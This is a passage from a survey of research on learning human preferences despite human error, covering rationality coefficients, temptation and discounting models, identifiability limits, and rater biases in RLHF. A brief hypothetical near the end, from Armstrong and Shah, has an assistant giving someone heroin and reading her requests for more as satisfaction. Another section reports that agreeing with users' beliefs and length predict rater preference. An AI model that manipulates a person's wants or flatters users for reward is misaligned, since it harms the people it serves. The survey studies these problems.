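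When the simulated people made many mistakes, the fitted β gave much lower regret than the common default of 1, and nearly matched the true β. Setting β too high did far more harm than setting it too low. Suppose Ana prefers coffee by 1 point but reaches for tea by mistake. An assistant that started at even odds and assumes β = 1 puts the probability that she prefers coffee at 27%, so it still has reason to ask her. If it assumes β = 5, the probability drops to 0.7% and it brews tea without asking. When the person is perfectly rational, a low β does little harm, because the true reward still fits their choices at least as well as any other.

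The point about rescaling still holds when there is plenty of data and the learner can consider a reward of any size. Ghosal and colleagues' assistant had five observations and a fixed list of 1,000 candidate rewards, so it couldn't always make up for a wrong β by choosing a larger or smaller reward.

The value of β also affects which kind of feedback an assistant should ask for. Jeon and colleagues found that demonstrations were best at first and comparisons were better for fine-tuning. Ghosal and colleagues later found that this order depends on how reliable people are. A demonstration is a choice among many options, so it can reveal a lot if the person is careful, but a careless person will often pick one of the many options that reveal nothing. For a comparison, the assistant can choose a pair in which either answer is useful. In simulations by Ghosal and colleagues, comparisons were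 more informative than demonstrations at low β, even when β was the same for both.

They also ran a study with seven people, who each gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five rewards. They deliberately made the controls for demonstrations slippery. Fitting β improved learning from demonstrations but made little difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. The benefit was especially large when the assistant could choose which kind of feedback to request. This is good evidence that fitting β helps when one kind of feedback is much harder to give than another, though the study was small and designed to create that difference. The method also requires people to pursue a reward that someone else assigned, and they may be more or less careful with their own goals.

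### Giving in to temptation

A fitted β describes how often a person falls short of her best option, but it can't describe a tendency to err in one direction. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, give the example of someone who smokes every day and wishes she could quit. A model that treats her mistakes as noise may predict her smoking very well and still be wrong about what she wants.

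Their main case is a person looking for lunch who prefers a vegetarian café but finds donuts hard to resist. They use *hyperbolic discounting*, which divides a reward d steps away by 1 + kd, where k is a constant. With k = 1 and a step of one day, a person takes $100 today over $110 tomorrow. She also prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30, but switches to the $100 when the thirtieth day comes.

The effect on lunch is easy to calculate with made-up numbers. Suppose the donut shop is three steps away and the café is two steps beyond it. Each meal brings one reward on arrival and another, positive or negative, one step later.

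| | Donuts | Café |
|---|---|---|
| Reward on arrival | 6 | 2 |
| Reward one step later | −4 | 4 |
| Total | 2 | 6 |
| Discounted value when she sets out | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Discounted value at the donut shop's door | 4.0 | 1.7 |

A person sets out for a café but passes a donut shop on the way and ends up eating donuts. Evans and colleagues call her *naive* if she doesn't foresee this. A *sophisticated* person has the same weakness but knows it, so she takes a longer route that avoids the donut shop.

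In one test, the assistant sees a person eat lunch at the donut shop twice and at the café once. A model that allows only for noise infers that she prefers donuts and treats the trip to the café as a mistake. The model of Evans and colleagues also allows for temptation, and assigns a 59% probability to her preferring the café. On the day she ate there, she took the long way, which would be odd for someone who prefers donuts but makes sense for someone avoiding temptation.

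Evans and colleagues checked this against human judgement. The 50 people who saw the three lunches were almost evenly split, with 54% (±7 points) thinking that she preferred the café. Support is clearer in another experiment, where 120 people rated explanations for a single trip. When she stopped for donuts, they rated giving in to temptation highest, and when she took the detour, they rated avoiding temptation highest. However, they had already seen two lunches that suggested she liked the café, and had been told that she knew which places were open.

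Without that knowledge, the detour has other possible explanations. It also led past a closed noodle shop, and she may have hoped to eat there, believing it was open. The assistant's model therefore has to allow for false beliefs as well as temptation. Whether more data could ever identify the right explanation is a separate question.

### When irrational behaviour reveals more

One might expect a perfectly rational person to be the easiest to learn from. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, show that this is often false. Their proof uses one decision with two options. Suppose coffee is worth 1, 2, 3 or 4 to Ana, and going without is worth 0. If she is rational, she takes the coffee every time whatever its value, so her behaviour reveals nothing about how much she likes it. If she is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1, she takes it with these frequencies:

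| Value of coffee | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Boltzmann-rational | 73% | 88% | 95% | 98% |

Each value produces a different frequency, so an assistant that knows her exact policy can tell which value is correct. The same argument works for any number of possible values. A noisy person's choices can therefore fully reveal her values in a situation where a rational person's choices would reveal nothing about them. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* excludes perfectly consistent experts from its results for a similar reason.

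The proposition describes an ideal case. The assistant would need many mornings to tell a frequency of 95% from one of 98%, and it has to know β to turn a frequency into a value.

The more practical examples involve systematic biases. Chan and colleagues simulated a driver who wants to move into a lane between two slower cars. A driver who plans seven steps ahead merges calmly however much she cares about speed. One who plans only three or five steps merges if she doesn't care much about speed, and otherwise swerves off the road to overtake. With four possible rewards, a perfect observation would provide 1.39 units of information about the driver's reward. Her behavior provided 0.70 units with a three-step horizon, 0.56 with a five-step horizon, and 0.004 with a seven-step horizon.

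They repeated the test on 20 small, randomly generated decision problems, using simulated people who overestimated their control over events, were too optimistic, thought only of the near future, or had one of several other biases. Every bias except feeling gains and losses unequally was more informative than rationality at some strength, provided the assistant had enough data and knew the bias exactly.

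The advantage disappeared when the assistant had the wrong model. When it modelled biased people as Boltzmann-rational with β = 10, its belief could end up less accurate than if it had ignored their behaviour. For example, a short-sighted person may walk to a small nearby reward because she hasn't looked far enough ahead to consider a larger one. The assistant infers that the larger reward can't be worth much more.

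The assistant's model of human error doesn't have to be perfect. In many of the simulations, an assistant that knew the kind of bias but not its strength still did much better than one that assumed the errors were noise. So did an assistant that assumed a different form of short-sightedness from the one the person had. These results suggest that finding out which biases people have is more important than measuring them precisely.

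Fitting β helps less. When Ghosal and colleagues tried it on simulated people, each with one of three biases, it reduced regret for those who were short-sighted and those who cared mainly about the most intense moment of an experience, but not for optimists. Even where it helped, the correct model of the bias often did much better. Part of the damage that Chan and colleagues found may come from their fixed β of 10, since a lower β would have made the assistant assign less probability to its wrong conclusions.

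### What raters compare

A model of human error also has to specify what people are trying to get right. Robots and game-playing programs often learn from raters who compare two short clips of behaviour. The usual model assumes that they prefer the clip with the higher sum of rewards. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, argue that people respond to how good the decisions were. In one of their examples, the first clip shows a car speeding towards a brick wall but ends before it crashes, and the second shows a car escaping a crash with a scrape. The first has the higher sum of rewards, because nothing bad has happened yet, but most people would prefer the second.

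Knox and colleagues propose that people compare the regret of each clip. When every action has a certain outcome, this is

regret = V(start) − (sum of rewards in the clip + V(end))

where V is the most reward anyone could still earn from that point. Suppose a robot loses 1 point per step until it reaches a door five steps away. One clip shows it taking two steps towards the door, and the other shows it taking two steps away.

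| | Sum of rewards | V(start) | V(end) | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Towards the door | −2 | −5 | −3 | 0 |
| Away from the door | −2 | −5 | −7 | 4 |

A rater has no preference between the clips under the usual model, but she picks the first one 98% of the time under the regret model with β = 1.

If raters compare regret, a learner that models them as comparing sums will infer the wrong rewards. In this example, it will infer that a step towards the door earns 2 points more than a step away, when in fact every step loses 1 point. The robot will still find this door, but if somebody moves the door, the robot may keep walking to where it used to be.

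The usual model can fail even if raters do compare sums. When both clips have the same length, adding a constant to the reward for each step doesn't change which has the higher sum. Raters would therefore give the same comparisons for a robot that loses 1 point per step as for one that gains 1 point per step, but the first should hurry to the door and the second should never go through it. Knox and colleagues prove that the usual model can't guarantee a reward whose best policies are the right ones in tasks like this, where runs can vary in length. It also can't guarantee this when raters make no errors or when clips are one step long. The regret model can, given unlimited comparisons.

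They then collected comparisons from people in a grid world. The regret model predicted these better, and the rewards it learned led to better policies. But the task had no chance events, so it couldn't show how people judge a bad decision with a lucky outcome, such as buying a winning lottery ticket. The regret model assumes they would rate it lower. It also assumes that raters can recognize the best action, which is less likely in a task they don't know well.

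The two models agree when both clips start from the same point, run to the end of the task and involve no chance events. This should cover the standard RLHF case, in which a rater compares two complete answers to the same request. The objection therefore applies mainly to clips that stop partway.

### How far a small error can spread

No model of people will be exactly right, so it matters whether a nearly correct model gives a nearly correct reward. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that it may not. They measure the model's error by the KL divergence, which is zero if two sets of probabilities are the same and grows as they differ more. For any task with a continuous range of actions and any set of observations, there is a possible human whose behaviour is arbitrarily close to the assistant's model, but whose θ the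 assistant infers with a squared error more than half the largest possible.

Suppose Ana can set her kettle to any temperature. The assistant expects people who like green tea to choose about 80 °C and people who like black tea to choose about 95 °C. This model is almost perfect, but it misses a very tall, narrow spike at 80.37 °C in the distribution of black-tea drinkers' choices, which accounts for only one morning in a thousand. If the assistant has only seen Ana use 80.37 °C, it will still conclude that she likes green tea.

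Hong and colleagues consider this contrived, because the odd habit has to fall exactly on the actions in the data. Their second theorem rules out such spikes by requiring the probability of each action to change smoothly with θ, in a sense called *strong log-concavity*. Roughly, if raising θ makes an action less likely, raising it further can't make the action more likely again. The theorem then gives

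average squared error in θ ≤ (2/c) × average divergence

where c measures how sharply the behaviour singles out one value of θ. Suppose θ is the gap between two drinks, β is 1, and the gap lies between −2 and 2. Then c is about 0.105. A divergence of 0.01 is roughly the difference between choosing an option 57% of the time and 50% of the time. The theorem then allows a typical error in the gap of up to 0.44. To halve that limit, the assistant would have to reduce the divergence to a quarter.

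They also give upper bounds on the divergence that particular biases can cause, but these bounds are very loose. With five actions, rewards of up to 1, and a person who discounts at 0.89 when the assistant assumes 0.9, the bound is 9. A model that picked among the five actions at random would have a divergence of at most 1.6.

Their experiments are therefore better evidence about specific biases than the formulas are. On three grid maps and in a spacecraft-landing game, they simulated people who misunderstood how the world worked, were short-sighted, or were still learning the task. The error in the reward stayed small whenever the divergence was small. They also trained a program to imitate ten people who played the landing game and tended to crash because they misjudged gravity. The assistant's estimate of the reward steadily improved as its model of the player moved from near-perfect play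 towards this imitation. In all these tests the unknown reward was a single number, such as the position of the landing pad, so they don't show what happens when θ has many parts that an error could confuse.

### Which errors are harmless

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ask which errors in a model of human behavior are harmless. They assume the assistant has unlimited data and call an error harmless if the learned reward ranks all policies as the true reward does or, by a weaker test, has the same optimal policies.

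| Assumed model | Still ranks every policy correctly | Still finds the best policies |
|---|---|---|
| People are optimal | Never, even if the model is right | Only if the model is right |
| People are Boltzmann-rational | If only β is wrong | If people choose the best action most often in every situation and every other action sometimes |

The weaker test explains why Boltzmann rationality works as well as it does. People's mistakes don't have to follow the exponential formula, as long as the best action is the most common one. The person who gives in to donuts fails this test because her most common action at the shop door is the wrong one. An assistant that assumes Boltzmann rationality will get her preferences wrong no matter how many of her lunches it observes.

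Skalse and Abate were surprised to find that almost no model of human behavior is robust to a wrong discount factor, which researchers often choose somewhat arbitrarily. Suppose a person with a discount factor of 0.5 per step can have a reward of 1 now or 3 in two steps. The later reward is worth 0.75 to her now, so she usually takes the 1. An assistant that assumes a discount factor of 0.9 concludes that the later reward must be less than 1.23. When it plans for her using 0.9, it also takes the 1, but if it had known the true reward, it would have valued waiting at 2.43. The models are similarly sensitive to wrong assumptions about how actions lead to outcomes.

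These results treat a learned reward as either right or wrong, and Skalse and Abate expected a nearly correct discount factor to give a nearly correct reward. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), they used a measure of distance and concluded that very mild misspecification can lead to very large errors in the reward. This is more pessimistic than Hong and colleagues' conclusion, but the two are compatible because Skalse and Abate consider every way in which behaviour could depart from the model, while Hong and colleagues' reassuring theorem covers only people whose behaviour changes smoothly with θ. Only data about people can settle whether they meet that condition.

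Two papers from 2026 give guarantees for more limited kinds of error. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* considers people who are slightly mistaken about the task, so that a reward close to the true one explains what they do. With enough data, the learned reward then works about as well in new settings as the one the person was following. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* studies a learner that cannot see the whole state and has to estimate it. The resulting distortion of each comparison is at most proportional to the error in the estimate and to the length of the clips. Neither guarantee would help in the donut example, since no reward close to the true one would explain why she stops at the shop.

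Another response is to avoid writing down a model of human error. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) proposes collecting behaviour on tasks where the reward is already known and training a system to infer reward directly from behaviour. Such a system could learn that people who walk towards a café and stop for donuts often wanted the café, without anyone describing temptation to it. But someone has to know what the people in the training data wanted, which is hardest to establish when they act against their own wishes.

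## Whether behaviour alone can separate preferences from mistakes

An assistant can start with a model of human error, or learn one from people whose wishes are already known. It would be simpler to infer both a person's wishes and her errors from her behaviour alone, but this is possible only if her reward function is *identifiable*, meaning that unlimited data would reveal it under the stated assumptions. When it isn't, watching her for longer doesn't help. For example, when a person is slightly mistaken about her task, the reward learned in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* keeps a bias that no number of demonstrations removes.

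### Harmless ambiguity and missing situations

Some ambiguity about rewards is harmless because it does not affect which behaviour is best. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call two reward functions *behaviourally equivalent* if they lead to the same optimal behaviour in every environment with the same states. In tasks that never end, multiplying every reward by the same positive number or adding the same amount to every reward does not change the optimal behaviour. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states are therefore equivalent to 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, which result from subtracting 1 and dividing by 3. An assistant that plans for this reward alone can use either version.

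Other ambiguity arises because the person hasn't faced choices that would distinguish between the possible preferences. In one of Amin and Singh's examples, an agent in a maze always takes the shortest path to a square called x. Perhaps only x is rewarding, or perhaps another square, y, has a smaller reward that the agent has no reason to settle for. An experimenter can find out by moving the walls. If the agent goes to y when y is at most four steps away and x is at least eleven, y must be worth something, and the distances indicate roughly how much.

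Amin and Singh prove that an experimenter who can rearrange the environment at will needs few experiments to measure a person's rewards. The experimenter first uses pairwise choices to find the best and worst states, then offers a choice between each remaining state and a gamble on those two. If Ana likes coffee most and cold milk least, and finds tea exactly as good as a 60% chance of coffee and a 40% chance of milk, then tea is worth 0.6 on a scale from 0 for milk to 1 for coffee. Each experiment halves the range of possible values for every state at once, so 24 experiments can measure 100 rewards to within 0.001.

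Real experimenters have less freedom to change the environment. Amin and Singh simulated mazes of 100 squares in which only the walls could change and the best square was worth 10. They made more than a thousand attempts to infer the rewards from a single maze, and even the most accurate misjudged some square's reward by more than 5 on average. Their method picks each new maze to rule out as many of the remaining reward functions as possible, and they prove that it needs only slightly more mazes than the best possible method.

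*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) describes exactly what stays hidden in a single environment when a person is Boltzmann-rational. Give every state an arbitrary number Φ, called its *potential*, and add this to the reward for each step:

Φ(present state) − γ × (expected Φ of the next state)

Over a whole run, the additions cancel except for the potential of the starting state, which no choice can affect, so Ana would behave the same way with or without them. But the additions depend on how actions lead to outcomes, so a reward that fits her behaviour in one kitchen may be wrong in another. Watching her in both kitchens would help. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a 2022 proof that rewards learned from environments with sufficiently different dynamics carry over to new ones, even if the learner can't identify them fully.

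All these results assume that the learner knows how a person's rewards lead to her choices. Amin and Singh, for instance, assume that she always chooses optimally.

### A planner and a reward

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) drops that assumption. It describes a person as a reward function R together with a *planner* p, which turns any reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all her reasoning, biases and mistakes, and her policy is p(R). A planner and a reward function are *compatible* with her policy if applying the planner to the reward function gives exactly that policy.

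Suppose the assistant already knows a person's complete policy, so it can predict what she would do in any situation. Her behaviour still can't rule out any reward function, because each one can be paired with a planner that ignores it and always outputs her actual policy. Observing her in more environments doesn't help, because the policy already covers them. Asking her doesn't help either, because her answers are also part of the policy, and only the planner determines whether they reflect what she wants.

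The assistant can't protect her by acting cautiously either. Whatever it does, its regret under some possible reward function is at least half the largest regret that any policy could have under any reward. Armstrong and Mindermann take this result from a 2017 paper by Tom Everitt and colleagues. It holds because a policy's regret under R and its regret under −R add up to the gap between the best and worst policies for R, so at least one of them is half the gap or more.

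Suppose the assistant can either serve Ana cake or take it away. One of these is worth 1 to her and the other −1, but the assistant doesn't know which. If it always serves the cake, it risks a regret of 2. If it flips a coin, its expected regret is 1 whichever she prefers, and no policy can guarantee less. An assistant that considered one of the two possible reward functions much more likely could do better on average, but it can't get those probabilities from her behaviour without assuming something about her planner.

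### Three explanations for a nightly slice of cake

Suppose Ana eats a slice of cake every night. Armstrong and Mindermann's proof uses three peculiar explanations that fit any behaviour, including this.

| Explanation | What she wants | How she chooses | What would help her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational cake lover | To do exactly what she does | Always takes the best action | Serving the cake |
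| Perfectly irrational cake hater | To avoid everything she does | Always takes the worst action | Taking the cake away |
| Creature of habit | Nothing | Follows a fixed routine whatever the reward | Nothing, since all outcomes are equal |

Her friends might say instead that she likes cake, would rather eat less of it, and gives in when there is some in the house. The assistant could then help by buying less cake.

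A scientist with several explanations for the same data would normally prefer the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that produces something. They argue that the rule fails here:

1. A program that produces a compatible planner and reward can also produce her policy, with one short extra instruction to apply the planner to the reward. No explanation is therefore much simpler than the policy itself.
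2. A short program can turn the policy into any of the three explanations in the table. All three are therefore almost as simple as an explanation can be.
3. Reversing both the planner and the reward leaves her behaviour unchanged and takes little extra code. For any correct explanation, there is one of about the same length in which she wants the exact opposite.
4. The correct explanation must also specify her biases, which probably takes much more information than her policy alone.

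They prove the first three steps for programming languages in which these operations are short, but the last step is a conjecture. To support it, they point to *anchoring*, the tendency of an irrelevant number to influence a judgement. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full explanation of a person has to include how strongly anchoring affects her and why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine.

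### Testing the premises

The argument depends on the conjecture more than it may seem to. Under a standard simplicity prior, each extra bit of program halves an explanation's probability. If the correct explanation needs 1,000 bits more than the creature-of-habit explanation, an assistant that prefers short programs will never choose it. But if the correct explanation is the shortest way to generate Ana's behaviour, a rival only 20 bits longer would be about a million times less likely. Armstrong and Mindermann give reasons to doubt that it is the shortest, including the long failure of philosophers and economists to find a simple rule for extracting wishes from behaviour. Even if it is the shortest, the reversed explanation is still a problem, because it may be only a few bits longer, and a difference that small can depend on the programming language.

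Someone could even design a language in which the correct explanation is the single character "0" and every alternative is very long. To do this, the designer would already have to know the correct explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by requiring the operations in their proof to be short, but nobody has a general definition of a reasonable language.

They also consider other measures of simplicity. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't rule out the creature of habit. It doesn't rule out the other two either if planners can read a reward function's code. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude all three, but it would still allow mixtures, such as a cake lover on weekdays and a creature of habit at weekends.

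They call an explanation "reasonable" if it agrees with human judgements about rationality. They don't define the term further, because a formal definition would nearly solve the problem. These judgements vary. In a 1984 study, Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations for the same behaviour. In a 1974 study of the Allais paradox, a puzzle about choosing between gambles, people disagreed about the rational answer, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

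Assuming full knowledge of the policy strengthens the result, since real assistants know less. But it also limits the evidence to behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann use a poker example to show that a person's reasoning could reveal more. Alice has a very strong hand, which Bob can beat only with two particular cards, and she calls his bet. She may want the money and call because she judges from the cards that she will win. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him by letting him win, and call because she judges from his confident play that he has those two cards. If Alice were a computer program, we could tell from her code which is true, provided its variables meant what their names suggest, but the parts of a human brain have no such labels.

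### Why accurate prediction isn't enough

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, made a related argument in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* (2015). He imagined a machine with unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. He thought that even for this machine, finding a reasonable approximation of what the person wants was far from a solved problem. He accepted that inference works in narrow domains where people are roughly rational and a simple model of their errors is about right, which may include driving from one place to another but probably not designing a city or running a company.

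An assistant that only has to match an expert gets better whenever it predicts her behaviour more accurately. To do better than her, it must decide which parts of her behaviour are mistakes. A perfect prediction includes the mistakes, so the assistant can't use predictive accuracy to identify them. Christiano expects a model of how people depart from their goals to be at least as hard to write as a complete model of human behaviour.

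In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried to learn the planner from data. They simulated 12 kinds of people moving around grids of 14 × 14 squares. One kind planned perfectly, five had a bias such as short-sightedness or overconfidence, and six were noisy versions of these. A neural network served as the planner, taking a map and a reward function and producing behaviour. Training adjusted the network, the rewards or both until the output matched the behaviour in 8,000 examples.

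The researchers assumed that each person plans in the same way on similar grids. This alone isn't enough, because someone who minimises −R behaves just like someone who maximises R. They therefore tried two further assumptions. In one version, they knew the rewards in 7,000 of the examples and used them to train the network before inferring the rewards in the other 1,000. In the other version, they knew no rewards but assumed that people are close to optimal, so they first trained the network to imitate a perfect planner and then adjusted the network and the rewards together.

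The scores below are the share of the maximum reward that a perfect planner would earn by pursuing the inferred rewards, averaged over each group of six.

| Method | People without noise | People with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Network, assuming people are optimal | 87% | 47% |
| Network, assuming people are Boltzmann-rational | 75% | 85% |
| Network trained on known rewards | 87% | 92% |
| Network and rewards learned together, from a near-optimal start | 87% | 86% |
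| Network and rewards learned together, from scratch | 3% | 3% |
| Exact calculation, assuming people are close to optimal | 96% | 48% |

The network that learned everything from scratch gave the best predictions but produced almost worthless rewards. On new grids, it predicted 72% of a perfect planner's moves, compared with 60% to 64% for the other networks. The exact calculation predicted only 26% of these moves but recovered rewards worth 98% of the maximum. Some of its wrong predictions are harmless because several moves are often equally good. The contrast is still strong evidence for Christiano's point that a better prediction doesn't necessarily mean a better estimate of what someone wants.

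Shah and colleagues conclude that replacing exact planning with a neural network reduced performance more than learning the biases improved it. Their results support this for simulated people who act without noise, including biased ones. With noisy simulated people, the learned planners did far better than the exact calculation, but the study had no exact planner designed for noisy people as a comparison. It also didn't test real people, whose biases may well differ from one task to another.

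### Assumptions that people share

People constantly judge what others want and where they go wrong, and their judgements often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share some assumptions they didn't learn from observation, because their theorem applies to people as much as to machines. These *normative assumptions*, as they call them, include beliefs about which wishes are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. Someone who assumes that people rarely hate everything they do can dismiss the idea of a perfectly irrational cake hater. Someone who also assumes that people hide food from themselves when they want to eat less can learn a lot from finding Ana's cake on the top shelf. The hope is that, given a few such assumptions, the rest could be inferred from data.

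The near-optimal start in Shah and colleagues' experiment is an assumption of this kind. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) uses another. Its method learns from several imperfect demonstrators without a model of how they err, but someone has to set limits in advance on how far each may fall short of the best, and the demonstrators' behaviour alone couldn't supply those limits.

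The human model in every assistance game also contains a normative assumption. In *How should AIs update a prior over human preferences?*, Armstrong argues that a prior over preferences is of little use without a "bridging law" that connects preferences to behaviour, and that finding this law is almost the whole problem. The usual law is that the human knows her reward and pursues it with some noise. Armstrong thinks an assistant following this law could give someone heroin, see her ask for more, and conclude that it had found an efficient way to satisfy her.

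Rohin Shah replies in the comments that an optimal assistant wouldn't do this to manipulate its own estimate. In an assistance game, the reward stays fixed throughout an episode, and under Bayes' rule the assistant can't expect an experiment to move its belief in a direction of its choosing. If it now thinks there is a 10% chance she wants heroin, the average of its possible later beliefs must also be 10%. But Shah accepts that it might offer her some to find out whether she likes it, misread her reaction and then give her more. So they disagree about whether the assistant would manipulate her deliberately. Neither thinks a prior can make up for a wrong bridging law.

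### Choosing from a short list of biases

Armstrong (2016), in *What does an imperfect agent want?*, suggested identifying people's biases and flagging them as mistakes for the machine to correct. If the list of possible biases is short, an assistant can infer at the same time, from a person's behaviour, which biases she has and what she wants, as Evans and colleagues did with temptation and false beliefs. De Peuter and Kaski (2022), in *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems*, built assistants that do this while giving advice. "Zero-shot" means the assistant has never seen the person work on the problem before.

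In one test, simulated tourists planned day trips from 100 sights. The assistant didn't know which of 20 topics interested each tourist or how much she was willing to spend. About half of the tourists had a form of anchoring that made them refuse to consider any sight more than 500 metres from their current route. If a tourist turns down a garden a kilometre away, she may dislike gardens or be unwilling to consider sights that far away. If she then adds a garden nearby, the second explanation becomes much more likely. Over 75 runs, the assistant that inferred whether a tourist had the bias led to significantly better trips after 11 interactions than assistants that assumed everyone had it or nobody did.

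The other test had 20 runs, in which simulated managers controlled the stock of three products but overestimated or underestimated demand. Managers without help earned 124 on average. A system that watched them for ten steps, inferred their rewards and biases, and then took over earned 166. Managers who received advice throughout earned 186, almost as much as the 188 earned by an automatic system that knew the true reward. Assuming a fixed bias, or no bias, again did worse than inferring it.

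Better inference explains only part of these gains. In the trip test, De Peuter and Kaski attribute more of the advantage over automation to the tourists' freedom to ignore bad advice. The simulated people also made decisions exactly as the assistant modelled them, with only their reward and bias unknown. The results are good evidence that behaviour can separate preferences from mistakes when the list of biases is right. The researchers didn't test people with a bias that wasn't on the list, and they doubt anyone could write a perfect model of a human.

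### When the model of the bias is right

Even an assistant that knows a person's bias exactly may not be able to work out what she wants. In *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, Skalse and Abate (2025) study people who don't discount future rewards by the same factor at each step. Only a constant factor guarantees that plans stay consistent over time, but hyperbolic discounting, as in the donut example, fits human behaviour better than a constant factor does.

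In their example, joining a gym gives a person a reward of −1, exercising one step later gives −16, and the benefit one step after that is 30. She divides a reward t steps away by 1 + t. At home, joining and exercising looks worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1. At the gym, exercising looks worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so she would rather go home. A naive person therefore joins but doesn't exercise. A sophisticated person foresees this and never joins, while a *resolute* person sticks to her original plan and exercises.

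An assistant that watches a naive person might infer very different rewards:

| | She wants to get fit | She enjoys joining |
|---|---|---|
| Joining | −1 | 1 |
| Exercising | −16 | −2 |
| Benefit one step later | 30 | 2 |
| Joining, as it looks at home | 1 | 1 |
| Exercising, as it looks at the gym | −1 | −1 |
| Exercising, with a constant discount factor of 0.9 | 11 | −0.2 |

Both sets of rewards lead to the same behaviour, even if she is Boltzmann-rational and the assistant knows how often she makes each choice. But an assistant that corrects her inconsistency by planning with a constant discount factor of 0.9 should encourage her to exercise under one set of rewards and let her go home under the other.

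Skalse and Abate prove that this can happen for any reward function in nearly every environment where tasks have a limited length. The only requirement on the person's discounting is that her discount for the first step differs from the constant factor the assistant will use. The result holds for naive, sophisticated and resolute people, given unlimited data and a correct model of how they discount.

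The theorem considers one environment at a time, so observing people in different situations could still help. At a gym where the benefit took two steps to arrive, exercising would look worth −6 to someone who wants to get fit and about −1.3 to someone who enjoys joining. At β = 1, the first person would exercise on 0.2% of visits and the second on 21%, so an assistant that knew how they discount could tell them apart.

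## Rater error and limited attention in comparisons

RLHF treats a rater's choice between two answers as a noisy measurement of the difference in their rewards. Some rater mistakes only make this measurement less precise, but others bias it no matter how many raters take part.

### Random slips and consistent errors

Suppose 90% of raters prefer answer A to answer B, but 10% of all labels come out reversed because someone misread the page or clicked the wrong button. A then wins

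0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%

of the comparisons. In the same way, a 60% preference shows up as 58%, and an even split stays even. As long as fewer than half of the labels are reversed, the majority in each pair still favours the same answer. A researcher who knows the slip rate can also work back from 82% to 90%. The slips do cost something, since measuring a nearly even preference as precisely as before takes about 1.6 times as many labels, but more data solve the problem.

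Now suppose raters make no accidental errors but favor long answers. The short answer is better by 1 point, but the long answer's length adds 1.5 to its log odds of being chosen. Raters then choose the worse answer 62% of the time. Hiring more raters with the same bias would strengthen the statistical evidence for the wrong ranking, and the reward model would still score the worse answer higher.

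Length is one of several features that can do this. *BiasReducer* (2026) also lists formatting and confident wording unrelated to whether a claim is right. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) collects evidence that long answers win too often in preference datasets, and that agreeing with the user's beliefs is among the best predictors of which answer people prefer. It argues that correcting for one such feature shifts training pressure onto others.

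Reward models can exaggerate the influence of these features. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), surface features had an average correlation of +0.36 with the choices of trained preference models but −0.12 with people's choices. The paper links the models' bias toward these features to imbalances in their training data.

### How often raters agree

Researchers rarely know the right answer to a comparison, so they usually measure agreement. In *TaP* (2025), people judging 300 pairs of answers agreed nearly 80% of the time. The experts who compared research reports for *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) agreed on 71.4% of 5,651 pairs. They agreed more often about law and science than about the arts and daily life.

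People also disagree with themselves. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged 75 pairs of chatbot answers a second time after three days. They chose the same answer 68% of the time. The rate was 74% when they had first called one answer much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better.

Rater error, close pairs and different tastes could each produce 71% agreement. If every pair had one right answer and raters made mistakes independently, that figure would mean that each rater was wrong about 17% of the time. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that some choices may have no preference behind them. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), 63% of the disagreements among five raters were between a tie and a definite choice, and raters agreed well when both picked a side.

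Averaging over raters helps with independent errors but costs more. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026) finds that a single rater's scores for text are unreliable, that moderate reliability requires three or four raters, and that good reliability costs about nine times as much as one rater.

Averaging doesn't remove an error that raters share. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *JudgmentBench*, had a language model write legal documents at three levels of quality and asked 51 lawyers to compare them. The lawyers picked the document meant to be better 66.9% of the time. The documents meant to be better were usually longer, so the researchers regenerated some of the worse ones to make them the longer ones and asked again. They estimate that about 66% of the lawyers' advantage over chance was associated with length. Some of that association may reflect sound judgement, since a thorough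 legal analysis often has to be long.

### Close calls and hidden differences

A nearly even vote can also mean that raters missed something. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, models this by letting attention vary from one comparison to the next:

log odds of choosing A over B = η + β × Δ

Here Δ is the true reward gap, or how much better A would seem to a rater who had taken in everything relevant. The *default* η is a bias towards one answer for reasons unrelated to the gap, for example because that answer is longer or comes first on the screen. The *attention multiplier* β acts as the rationality coefficient, but depends on how easy the difference is to see.

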